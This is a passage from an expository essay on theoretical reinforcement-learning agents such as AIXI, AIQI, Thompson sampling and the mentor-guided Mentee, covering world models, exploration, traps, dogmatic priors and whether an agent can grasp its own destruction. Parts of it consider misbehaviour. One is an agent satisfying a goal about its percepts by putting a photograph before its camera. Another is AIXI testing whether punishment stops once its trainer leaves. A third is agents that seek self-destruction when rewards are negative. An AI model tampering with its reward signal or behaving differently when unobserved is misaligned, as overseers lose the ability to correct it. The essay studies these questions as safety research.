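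AIXI makes this trade-off implicitly. A program for Cai's colours contains the physics and the bridge without separating them, and AIXI weights the program by its total length. Hypothesis B gets the higher weight if its physics saves more bits than its bridge adds.

### Goals about the world and goals about percepts

One can reply to Bensinger that an agent needs only the total. AIXI chooses actions by their expected reward, and the reward is part of the percept. If two hypotheses agree about every percept, AIXI will act the same way whichever is true, so it loses nothing by not separating the physics from the bridge. Bensinger allows in a footnote that one can treat Cai's whole model as "just a bookkeeping device" for assigning probabilities to colours.

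The reply works for an agent whose goal is about its percepts, but people usually want an agent to achieve something in the world. If we want a clean floor and the agent's goal is only for its camera to show one, it can put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. It may predict its percepts perfectly, including what it would see if it removed the photograph, and still have no reason to clean. To prefer that the floor actually be clean, it needs a goal that refers to the floor, and therefore hypotheses in which it can identify a floor.

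AIXI's programs share no list of states on which a designer could define a goal. Separating physics from perception would help, because the designer could then define the goal on the physical part. But the choice between hypotheses that predict the same observations would then matter. In Baisero and Amato's corridor, "the loading end gives the agent a load" and "the loading end does nothing" are two such hypotheses. An agent that wants to deliver loads but doesn't know the rules would have to rely on its prior to choose between them, and it could never check whether it chose correctly.

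Another reason Bensinger wants explicit bridges is that they would let an agent ask what hardware its perceptions depend on, and so how damage to that hardware would affect them.

### Acting well without a world model

Even if only predictions matter to a reward-seeking agent, it may not need to predict every percept. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts only its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less, so it could ignore a display of random colours that AIXI's mixture has to predict.

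AIQI learns by comparing its past predictions with the returns it later received. The return for a cycle is available only after the later rewards have arrived, so AIQI predicts returns over a fixed number of cycles and uses a set of predictors in rotation. Each predictor records a return only at long intervals, so that its last return is complete by its next turn.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come as close to optimal as one likes, and their proof gives settings that are sufficient. Suppose we scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, let each reward count 10% less than the one before, and want AIQI's expected return to eventually stay within 0.1 of the best possible. Then it is enough for AIQI to look 66 cycles ahead, round returns down to one of 1,000 levels, rotate 104 predictors and act at random once in a thousand cycles. The theorem doesn't give a limit on how long AIQI will take to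 get that close.

Realizability is a more demanding assumption for AIQI than for AIXI. AIXI's hypothesis class only has to contain the true environment. AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictors, so its hypothesis class must also correctly account for its own behaviour. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

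AIQI has no world model, so when it learns from another policy's history, it learns to predict that policy's returns. Kim and Lee prove that it can then keep choosing badly even where optimal behaviour is learnable. AIXI, however, can learn to act optimally from such a history if any policy can, because what it learns about the environment holds whichever policy is acting.

### When a world model is unavoidable

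*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is no "model-free" route to a general agent. This is consistent with AIQI because the two results are about different kinds of agent. AIQI has one reward to maximize. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can be given many different goals, including long series of subgoals, and that achieves each goal almost as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from this agent's choices.

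Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ 70% of the time. We ask the agent to try a in s ten times. Before it starts, it uses an opening action to bet either that at most k tries will lead to s′ or that more than k will. A perfect agent bets on "more than six", which has a 65% chance, but not on "more than seven", which has a 38% chance. By asking about every k and noting where the agent switches bets, we learn that the probability is about 0.7, even if we knew nothing about the environment beforehand.

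For an agent that can handle goals with n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best agent, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.7, δ at 10% and n at 1,000, this is about 0.02. Longer goals require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model. They also point out that finding a model in an agent's policy does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

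Their proof assumes that the agent sees the true state, that its policy is deterministic, and that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. They left open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about hidden variables.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only observations, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same, though no experiment could then tell the states apart. This is possible because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true states, not by what the agent sees, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The agent can place the right bet and then move at random, since with no time limit it will eventually make all the attempts.

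Such an agent has to know the transition probabilities, but it can't have learned them from observations alone. Someone must have built them in or trained the agent with a signal based on the true states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if the goals refer only to observations. So the extension does not weaken the limit that observational equivalence sets. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold with a time penalty, because moving at random would no longer be a good way to carry out the bet.

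In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) tests agents in partly observed worlds by having them bet on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given set of observations. To bet well, an agent must keep track of the predictions that make up a PSR, at least where they are clear-cut. For example, if the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible by an average of 2%, and half the bets have a favourite with a chance of at least 75%, the agent can put no more than 6% of its probability on the wrong side of those bets. Good betting doesn't reveal the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce identical observations.

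The theorem also limits what the agent can forget and still bet well. In the tiger problem, the histories "left, left" and "right, right, right, left" end with the same sound. But the next sound has an 83% chance of coming from the left after the first history and from the right after the second. An agent that remembered only the last sound would place the same bet after both histories, and after one of them it would lose more often than not.

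Simple bets show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with known odds, and repeating the offer with different odds until the agent switches.

All this applies only to the distinctions that the tasks test. Alice could collect 1s without ever learning Everett's rule, but if she also has to bet on his reply to a 0, she can't rely on doing well without learning the rule.

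## Which actions to try, and when experiment stops

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward given its own beliefs, so it explores only for the extra reward that the information may bring. That is why Alice tries a 0 and why the agent in the tiger problem listens. AIXI makes the same calculation with its mixture of environments. Sometimes such an agent calculates that an experiment is not worth the risk, and then it may never find out whether the risk was real.

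### A bet that Alice declines

Suppose Everett gives Alice 0.1 points whenever she sends a 0, and she has never sent a 1. She believes that her first 1 will change him permanently. With probability p, he will give her 1 point in that round and in every later one. Otherwise he will never give her anything again, whatever she sends. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before (a discount factor of 0.9).

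Sending 0s forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. Sending a 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't, or 10p on average. Alice should therefore send a 1 only if p is above 0.1. If p is 0.05, a 1 is worth 0.5, so she sends a 0. She gets 0.1 points, which both hypotheses predicted with certainty, so p stays at 0.05 and she makes the same choice in the next round. Every prediction she tests will come true, but she will never send a 1 or learn what it does.

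This is reasonable given her beliefs, but if she is in the lucky world, she gets only a tenth of the reward she could have had.

She avoids sending a 1 mostly because failure is permanent. If a failed 1 earned nothing in that round but left her free to go back to sending 0s, sending a 1 would be worth 10p + 0.9(1 − p), which is more than 1 whenever p is above 1.1%. The table gives the value of p above which she would send a 1.

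| | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is permanent | 10% | 10% |
| Failure lasts one round | 1.1% | 0.11% |

A more patient Alice is more willing to experiment, but only if she can recover.

Even an agent that can always recover may stop experimenting too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and a second action that gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the second action never giving a reward, 25% to it giving one from the start, and smaller and smaller probabilities to the rewards starting at later steps. The discount factor is again 0.9. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every step is worth 1, never trying the second action is worth 0.5 and trying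 it once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent experiments.

Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another try at any later time is worth less than 0.46. The agent never tries again, even if the action starts to give a reward at step 101. By the same reasoning, a single failure at step 9 would have been enough to stop it from trying again.

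### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this kind of caution into a general construction. Pick any computable policy π, however silly, and start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever. Then combine the two in a new mixture

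ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than one, but Bayes' rule rescales them.) This is a legitimate prior for AIXI, because it still gives some weight to every environment in the class. It corresponds to a universal machine on which the program for ν happens to be very short.

The theorem applies to any history in which the agent has followed π so far. If ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε from then on, π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′.

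The proof uses the fact that ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π. The agent's observations therefore cannot change the relative weights of ν and ξ, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) respectively. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it can expect at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, whereas the agent can expect more than ε under both by keeping to π.

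With ε at 0.05, the weights are about 95% and 5%, the same as Alice's odds. If π is "always send 0", worth 0.1 on this scale, AIXI sends 0s forever. AIXI would abandon π only if the future reward it expected from π fell close to zero.

Leike and Hutter give examples of how badly this can go. If the task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI also gets only a third right, though it could get half by tossing a coin. With slot machines, it can keep playing forever on any machine that pays something on average. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because later punishment can't deter it. A Bayesian agent also avoids the problem if it looks further and further ahead over time and considers only worlds where it sees the state and can always return to any state, since none of these worlds contains hell.

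The dogmatic prior hardly affects AIXI's predictions. It lowers the weight of the true environment by a factor of at most 2/ε, or 40 in this case, so the bound on AIXI's total squared prediction error rises by at most ln 40, or about 3.7. An odd choice of universal machine therefore does little harm to a system that only predicts, but it can harm AIXI, which may never take the actions that would show that the dangers it expects aren't real.

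### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. Suppose that a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then there is a history after which the two act differently. One of the computable environments reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

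A second claim for AIXI rests on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its expected reward in each environment, weighted by the environment's simplicity and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of this measure, but this is true only if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that, for any machine the measure uses, AIXI can be given another that brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also show that the measure can use a machine under which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, there is a machine that scrambles the first m actions with random bits, so that AIXI expects its actions to make no difference and every policy is optimal.

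One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural and hope that their results will help in the search for natural ones, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but the weights never converge. One could instead require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine. But with ε at 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs only 5 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translation in the other direction gets longer as π gets more complex, so limiting its length does little to exclude a simple dogma. One would also have to justify the choice of reference machine.

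The reply has force against the extreme cases, because a machine on which hell has one of the shortest programs is a strange choice. But the underlying problem can arise without a strange machine, since Alice gave up with an ordinary-looking 5%. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards most has to start collecting them before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and then doesn't explore enough to correct the prior's bias.

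### Asymptotic optimality

Even if an agent can't avoid mistakes at first, we can require that it eventually stop making them. Let V*(h) be the expected value of the best policy for the true environment after history h, and V(h) the expected value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the shortfall V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average of the shortfall over all steps so far.

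Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that pulls the bad machine in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good one otherwise, is weakly optimal because its mistakes become rare. It is not strongly optimal, because the mistakes never stop and, with a discount factor of 0.9, each one causes a shortfall of at least 0.1.

AIXI meets neither standard. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it is not even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard. Kim and Lee cite a sharper form of their result, in which no deterministic policy can guarantee that its shortfall will eventually stay within any margin smaller than a quarter of the full range of values. So AIXI would fail this test even with the most natural prior. The usual remedy, according to *Embedded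 Universal Predictive Intelligence*, is to add a component that explores, such as Thompson sampling.

### Thompson sampling over environments

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, apply it to whole environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
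2. Find the best policy for that environment, as though it were certainly the true one.
3. Follow this policy for one effective horizon, which is long enough that everything later counts for only a small fraction of the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, this is 44 steps.
4. Update the weights on everything that happened, make the fraction smaller, and start again.

They prove that in every environment in the class, the expected shortfall goes to zero. This standard is called asymptotic optimality in mean. It allows serious mistakes to continue forever, as long as their probability goes to zero. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the shortfall shrinks.

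The method works because the true environment never loses all its weight. Any other environment that keeps its weight must predict well along the histories the agent produces. The agent follows that environment's best policy from time to time, so the environment must also predict the results of that policy well. If it wrongly predicts high rewards, the agent will eventually draw it, try its policy and find that the rewards are lower than predicted.

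The guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, including dogmatic priors. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls such guarantees objective, unlike Legg-Hutter intelligence, which he considers entirely subjective.

If Alice used Thompson sampling, she would draw the generous version of Everett 5% of the time, so she would send her first 1 after about 20 draws on average. After that, there is a 95% chance she would never earn anything again. When she sends the 1, she gives up a value of 1 for an average of 0.5.

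Thompson sampling can be wasteful even when no action has permanent effects. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first pays, say, 0.99 points per pull, one of the other 100 pays 1 point, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 point less over 100 pulls than an agent that knows which machine is best. Thompson sampling never plays the first machine, because it is never the best, and loses about 50 points while it searches.

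It also falls short of strong optimality, because the agent commits to each draw. In one example, the agent never stops testing a two-step detour that might one day lead to a higher reward. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it goes on because that is the best action in the environment it has drawn. With a discount factor of 0.9, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 each time.

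### Agents that seek knowledge

Thompson sampling tries only policies that might be the best. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have no interest in external reward and try whatever will teach them most. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe three versions. The first earns the fall in the entropy of its posterior, which measures its uncertainty in bits. The other two earn reward for surprise, like the agent that always chose to play with the alarm machine. (In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, such agents are a special case of AIXI with a more general utility function.)

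In Alice's position, with p at 0.05, the first version expects to gain 0.29 bits from sending a 1 and none from sending a 0. It sends the 1 immediately, and would do so even if p were one in a million, because it ignores how the knowledge affects its prospects. If the prior has finite entropy, though, the amount it can learn is limited, so its curiosity eventually runs out.

Knowledge is hard to measure. Viteri and colleagues give an agent a choice between learning four unknown bits at once and learning three of them one at a time, never learning the fourth. An agent rewarded for the number of bits it learns prefers the four. An agent rewarded for the total change in its probabilities gets 1.875 for the four bits and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the three, so it chooses to learn less. Summing rewards without a discount causes a different problem. In the alarm example, an agent rewarded for information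 learns 2 bits on average whether it inspects the machine or just waits, so the total gives it no reason to inspect.

Viteri and colleagues propose scoring a policy by how well its history lets someone reproduce what other policies would have observed. They tried short-range versions of this score on 22 small sets of possible worlds. In 18 of them, the version that minimizes average error did better than a standard measure of belief change on longer tests that it had not optimized for. But they also show that no score can make exploration complete if learning one thing rules out learning another. In one example, the agent's first action reveals one of two bits and makes the other impossible to learn.

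Some agents seek reward most of the time and knowledge occasionally. BayesExp, which Lattimore developed with Hutter, acts like AIXI until the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, then explores for one effective horizon. The threshold falls over time, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2016, Leike and colleagues still considered open the question of whether an agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal by making some of its choices at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented such an agent, Inq, whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn over periods of various lengths. The proof of its optimality applies to geometric discounting (which Alice uses) and similar schemes.

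### The gridworld experiments

Researchers had studied most of these agents only in theory until Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built small versions of them and tested them in a square maze. The agent received a reward of −1 for stepping onto an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and, with some fixed probability, 100 for standing on a dispenser. It saw only which of the four adjacent tiles were walls, so a dispenser looked like an empty tile until it dispensed a reward.

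A mixture over all possible mazes was too large to compute, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion arrangements. The experiments used two substitutes. In one, the agent knew the maze and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which gives 100 hypotheses for a 10 × 10 grid. In the other, it held a separate belief about each tile. The agents planned with the same kind of tree search as the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI.

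*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind this work, reports results for a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. It took far longer than the Bayesian agent to start collecting rewards because it kept committing to poor policies. It still did much better than a standard learning method that explores by acting at random.

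In one illustrated run, the information-seeking agent reached the dispenser at step 72 and had visited every accessible tile by step 200. In a test with a source of noise, the two surprise-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

The choice of hypotheses also mattered. The Bayesian agent with separate beliefs about each tile earned less than the one that knew the maze, partly because it kept searching after it had found the only dispenser, since finding one did not change its beliefs about the other tiles. Unexpectedly, in the version with a known maze, the Bayesian reward seeker earned significantly less than the two surprise seekers, and Aslanides had no good explanation.

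These demonstrations were small and used hand-picked hypotheses and approximate planning, so they show how the agents tend to behave more than how well they perform. The standard maze also contained nothing that could do lasting harm.

### Traps

Suppose Alice sends her 1 and Everett stops paying. Her shortfall is now zero, because no policy could earn anything from here. Every definition of asymptotic optimality compares her with the best policy from her present position, so she is acting optimally by all of them. Leike and colleagues warn that the standard therefore gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, in case they contain something valuable.

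A stricter measure is regret, the total reward an agent loses from the start compared with the best informed policy. Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment is recoverable, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has followed even the worst policy for a long time can switch to the best one and expect nearly the same value from then on as if it had followed the best one throughout. Alice's world isn't recoverable. With a constant discount factor, many gentler worlds aren't either, because the agent never looks further ahead than it did at the start, so recovery would have to get faster and faster.

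Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger is general. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up. If it tried a plan only a finite number of times in such a situation, there would be a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent has to do well in every computable environment, including that one, so it must try the plan again.

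It follows that, with probability 1, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause it with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", since a person or an autopilot that cannot destroy itself has lost most of its abilities. A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal agents.

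Kim and Lee's AIQI has the same problem. It never stops making occasional random moves, so it will eventually take any short series of actions. If AIQI were in Alice's position and acted at random once in a thousand steps, it would send a 1 after about 2,000 rounds on average, even if it always predicted a better return from sending 0.

This gives AIXI's defenders a better reply than the appeal to natural priors. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. The defence works for Alice if she has good reason to put the chance of ruin at 95%, but not for a dogmatic AIXI that puts it at 95% only because of its universal machine. Since the two agents have the same odds and will see the same percepts, neither can find out from experience whether its caution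 is justified.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

One solution is to have a mentor explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, keeps beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy, and estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor choose its actions for various numbers of steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would.

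Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Both results depend on finite entropy, which means Mentee can learn only a finite amount, so eventually the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it. Mentee can then accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it won't choose a policy that it expects to earn less. The proof assumes that the mentor's real policy is among Mentee's hypotheses and that how far ahead Mentee looks doesn't grow without limit.

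The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 gridworld with dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and it handed over control in only about 7% of steps. Mentee's results depended largely on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the experiment shows how much a reliable mentor can help but leaves open how to find one.

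In exchange, Mentee gives up any guarantee of doing better than its mentor. If Alice's mentor never sends a 1, Alice may never learn what sending a 1 does, even if Everett is generous. Cohen and colleagues would prefer to let the mentor veto dangerous actions if the mentor could always recognize the danger. But people avoid many dangerous actions only because they would never think of trying them, and they might not see the danger when an agent proposed one.

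Mentee has no such protection when it acts on its own beliefs. If it generalizes badly from what the mentor has shown it, it can still enter a trap while only trying to collect reward.

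## Can an agent learn that the world can destroy it?

An agent in a trap earns nothing, but it keeps running. An agent on a real computer could also stop running, because of a power cut, a fire or a falling anvil. Critics of AIXI argue that it could never understand this sort of danger and might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. (AIXI needs unlimited computation, so both sides usually have in mind a good approximation that runs on a physical machine.)

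### The anvil argument

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger restates and extends it in *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue between Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, and Rob, who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger. It has five steps:

1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is an environment that receives actions and returns percepts.
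2. In none of these hypotheses does the environment change the process that chooses AIXI's actions.
3. AIXI therefore can't represent its own destruction.
4. Experience can't teach it about its destruction either, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has.
5. AIXI therefore has no reason to protect its computer, and it may drop an anvil on it.

AIXI's defenders accept the first two steps. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI believes its policy is fixed, whatever happens in the environment. This belief is built into AIXI's formula, where each max over a future action represents a choice AIXI expects to make with its memory and abilities intact. Even when AIXI considers a future in which an anvil lands on its computer, the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in the next cycle.

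Rob can't say exactly what AIXI would expect after the blow. It might expect to see the same laboratory, to see more clearly without a gritty camera lens, or even to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems like this one, concludes that agents in the real world must be able to reason about themselves as physical systems with parts that can change.

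### Teaching AIXI to be careful

AIXI acts on the rewards it expects, so it could learn to avoid anvils even if it can't represent its own destruction. Xia suggests that a trainer watch AIXI and lower its reward as it lifts an anvil or approaches the rim of a volcano.

Rob argues that some dangers give no warning. Trainers can teach most robots to stay away from cliffs, but a mountain rescue robot has to work near the edge, where one wrong step is fatal. He also argues that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, which is not quite the same as what is dangerous. If it came across a danger that its trainers would overlook, it would expect no punishment and take no precautions.

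Small punishments also don't stop AIXI from suspecting that there is something good at the bottom of the cliff. If it sees a 1% chance of a prize worth 1,000 points, that chance is worth 10 points, and a punishment of 5 points won't keep it from jumping. A big enough punishment might have to match all the reward AIXI could still earn, and then avoiding it could dominate everything AIXI did. AIXI might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button. When the trainer left, it would have good reason to test whether approaching the edge still brought punishment.

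Xia suggests building the fear into AIXI's hypotheses. The designers could delete every hypothesis in which high rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but they would have to list every image that a camera might show just before a fatal accident. They could also start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Rob replies that such a powerful false belief would probably distort AIXI's other beliefs, and that if it didn't, AIXI would eventually test the belief and discover that it was false.

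Rob's answers show only that training can fail. One reader of the dialogue commented that his children would have made this kind of mistake if their parents hadn't watched them. Punishment could also come from sensors in the machine's casing instead of a person with a button. The sensors could lower the reward whenever something strained the casing, even when nobody was watching. That would handle the unsupervised test, but not dangers that give no warning.

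Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. The obvious reply is that people feel pain, and those who can't sometimes blind themselves, lose limbs to untreated injuries or die in reckless stunts. Rob adds that some human dualists look forward to what comes after death. They accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete destruction frees it. So the human example supports Hutter only if AIXI has something like pain. Wyeth, who defends AIXI, agrees that including it would be wise.

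### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses may include its death after all. AIXI considers some defective environments, whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability of death:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history, a is the newest action and L is the probability that no percept arrives. An agent's policy chooses a new action only after a new percept arrives, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again.

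Martin and colleagues compare this with a second model of death, in which the agent enters a state where it receives the same percept forever, with a reward of 0. The hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is such a state. Martin and colleagues prove that any given policy has the same value under both models, because rewards of 0 add nothing to the total. AIXI can therefore take its death into account when planning without having any concept of death.

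*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 1 point. The risky action earns 2 points, but half the time the interaction ends before the points arrive. The first reward counts for one half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so an agent that knew these rules would choose the safe action.

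This result depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 points per cycle while it is alive, and each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Living is then worth 9 and dying is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, living is worth −1. Dying is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no percepts and so no rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. In most models, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A designer can restore this property by adding a death state with a reward of −1 per cycle, which makes dying worth −10.

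Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this reversal as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it was capable enough, so it would not keep making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### Would AIXI expect to die?

A hypothesis about death is of little use to an agent that gives it almost no weight. Rob makes this point when Xia suggests adding programs that halt. He argues that for any program that reproduces AIXI's past and then stops, a simpler one reproduces the same past and continues. To an agent that has only ever received numbers, the end of all percepts would be as surprising as the word "pineapple". Xia replies that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Rob answers that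 a real agent's history is never that neat, and that every run of zeros in it has so far ended.

Rob's argument is convincing for programs that stop at some arbitrary moment, but less so for programs that simulate the room. If such a program takes AIXI's percepts from a simulated cable between the camera and the computer, the picture goes dark when a simulated anvil cuts the cable, and the program would need a special rule to keep it going. AIXI could safely gather evidence for this hypothesis by unplugging the camera for a moment. If its reward arrives by a similar cable, it could learn to expect no reward after the anvil falls. Nobody has proved which kind of program would have more weight by the time AIXI found an anvil.

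It is also unclear whether missing probability has anything to do with death. An environment may be defective because its program gets stuck in an endless calculation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and considers it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Under that interpretation, the agent needs a rule for what to assume. If it assumes the worst, it assigns the missing part the lowest possible reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers that one too, so the agent has no reason to seek death.

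### What survival teaches

Even if missing probability does mean death, AIXI's only evidence about its risk of dying comes from the cycles it survives. For any risky environment, there is a safe version that returns the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe version gains weight relative to the risky one. The table assumes that the two start with equal weights, that the agent considers no other environments, and that the true chance of death is 10% per cycle.

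| Cycles survived | Weight of the risky version | Estimated chance of death in the next cycle | Share of such agents still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along any series of actions, whatever the true risk. The proof applies AIXI's general bound on total squared prediction error to a version of the environment with no risk of death.

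AIXI is right to treat survival as evidence of safety. An outsider with the same prior who watched the same agent survive would draw the same conclusion. But the agent can't learn from the opposite evidence, because that would be its own death. However, as the last column shows, the odds of the risky version in this example always equal the share of agents still alive, so an agent has to be very lucky to become badly overconfident.

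The theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. Suppose AIXI can either stay on a cliff, which is safe, or jump, which is certain death. If it begins with a strong suspicion that the jump is fatal, it will stay. It will become sure that it won't die, but its suspicion that jumping would kill it will never fade. This protective belief comes from its prior. An AIXI that started out thinking the jump was harmless would not learn otherwise by staying on the cliff.

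People get around this by watching others. Rob can see other people die and conclude that he is mortal, because he thinks he is like them. AIXI could watch an anvil smash an identical machine and predict the scene correctly, but Rob argues that it would have no way to count itself among such machines. One reader suggested connecting several machines so that each could read the others' inputs. If an anvil hit one, the rest could see what happened to its input. AIXI might then conclude that anvils ruin inputs, including its own, but it would not learn that something in the world could change how it makes decisions.

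### When something else picks the action

An anvil that cuts every cable is in one respect easier for AIXI to handle, because AIXI can treat the dead camera and motors as facts about its environment. Damage is harder to handle when it leaves the camera and motors working but changes which action the computer selects.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives an example that he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per cycle for cleaning the corridor and 3 for cleaning the reactor room, but in one of every five cycles in the reactor room, a flipped bit makes it ram a wall and lose 20 points instead. Cleaning the reactor room then earns an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6 points per cycle, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

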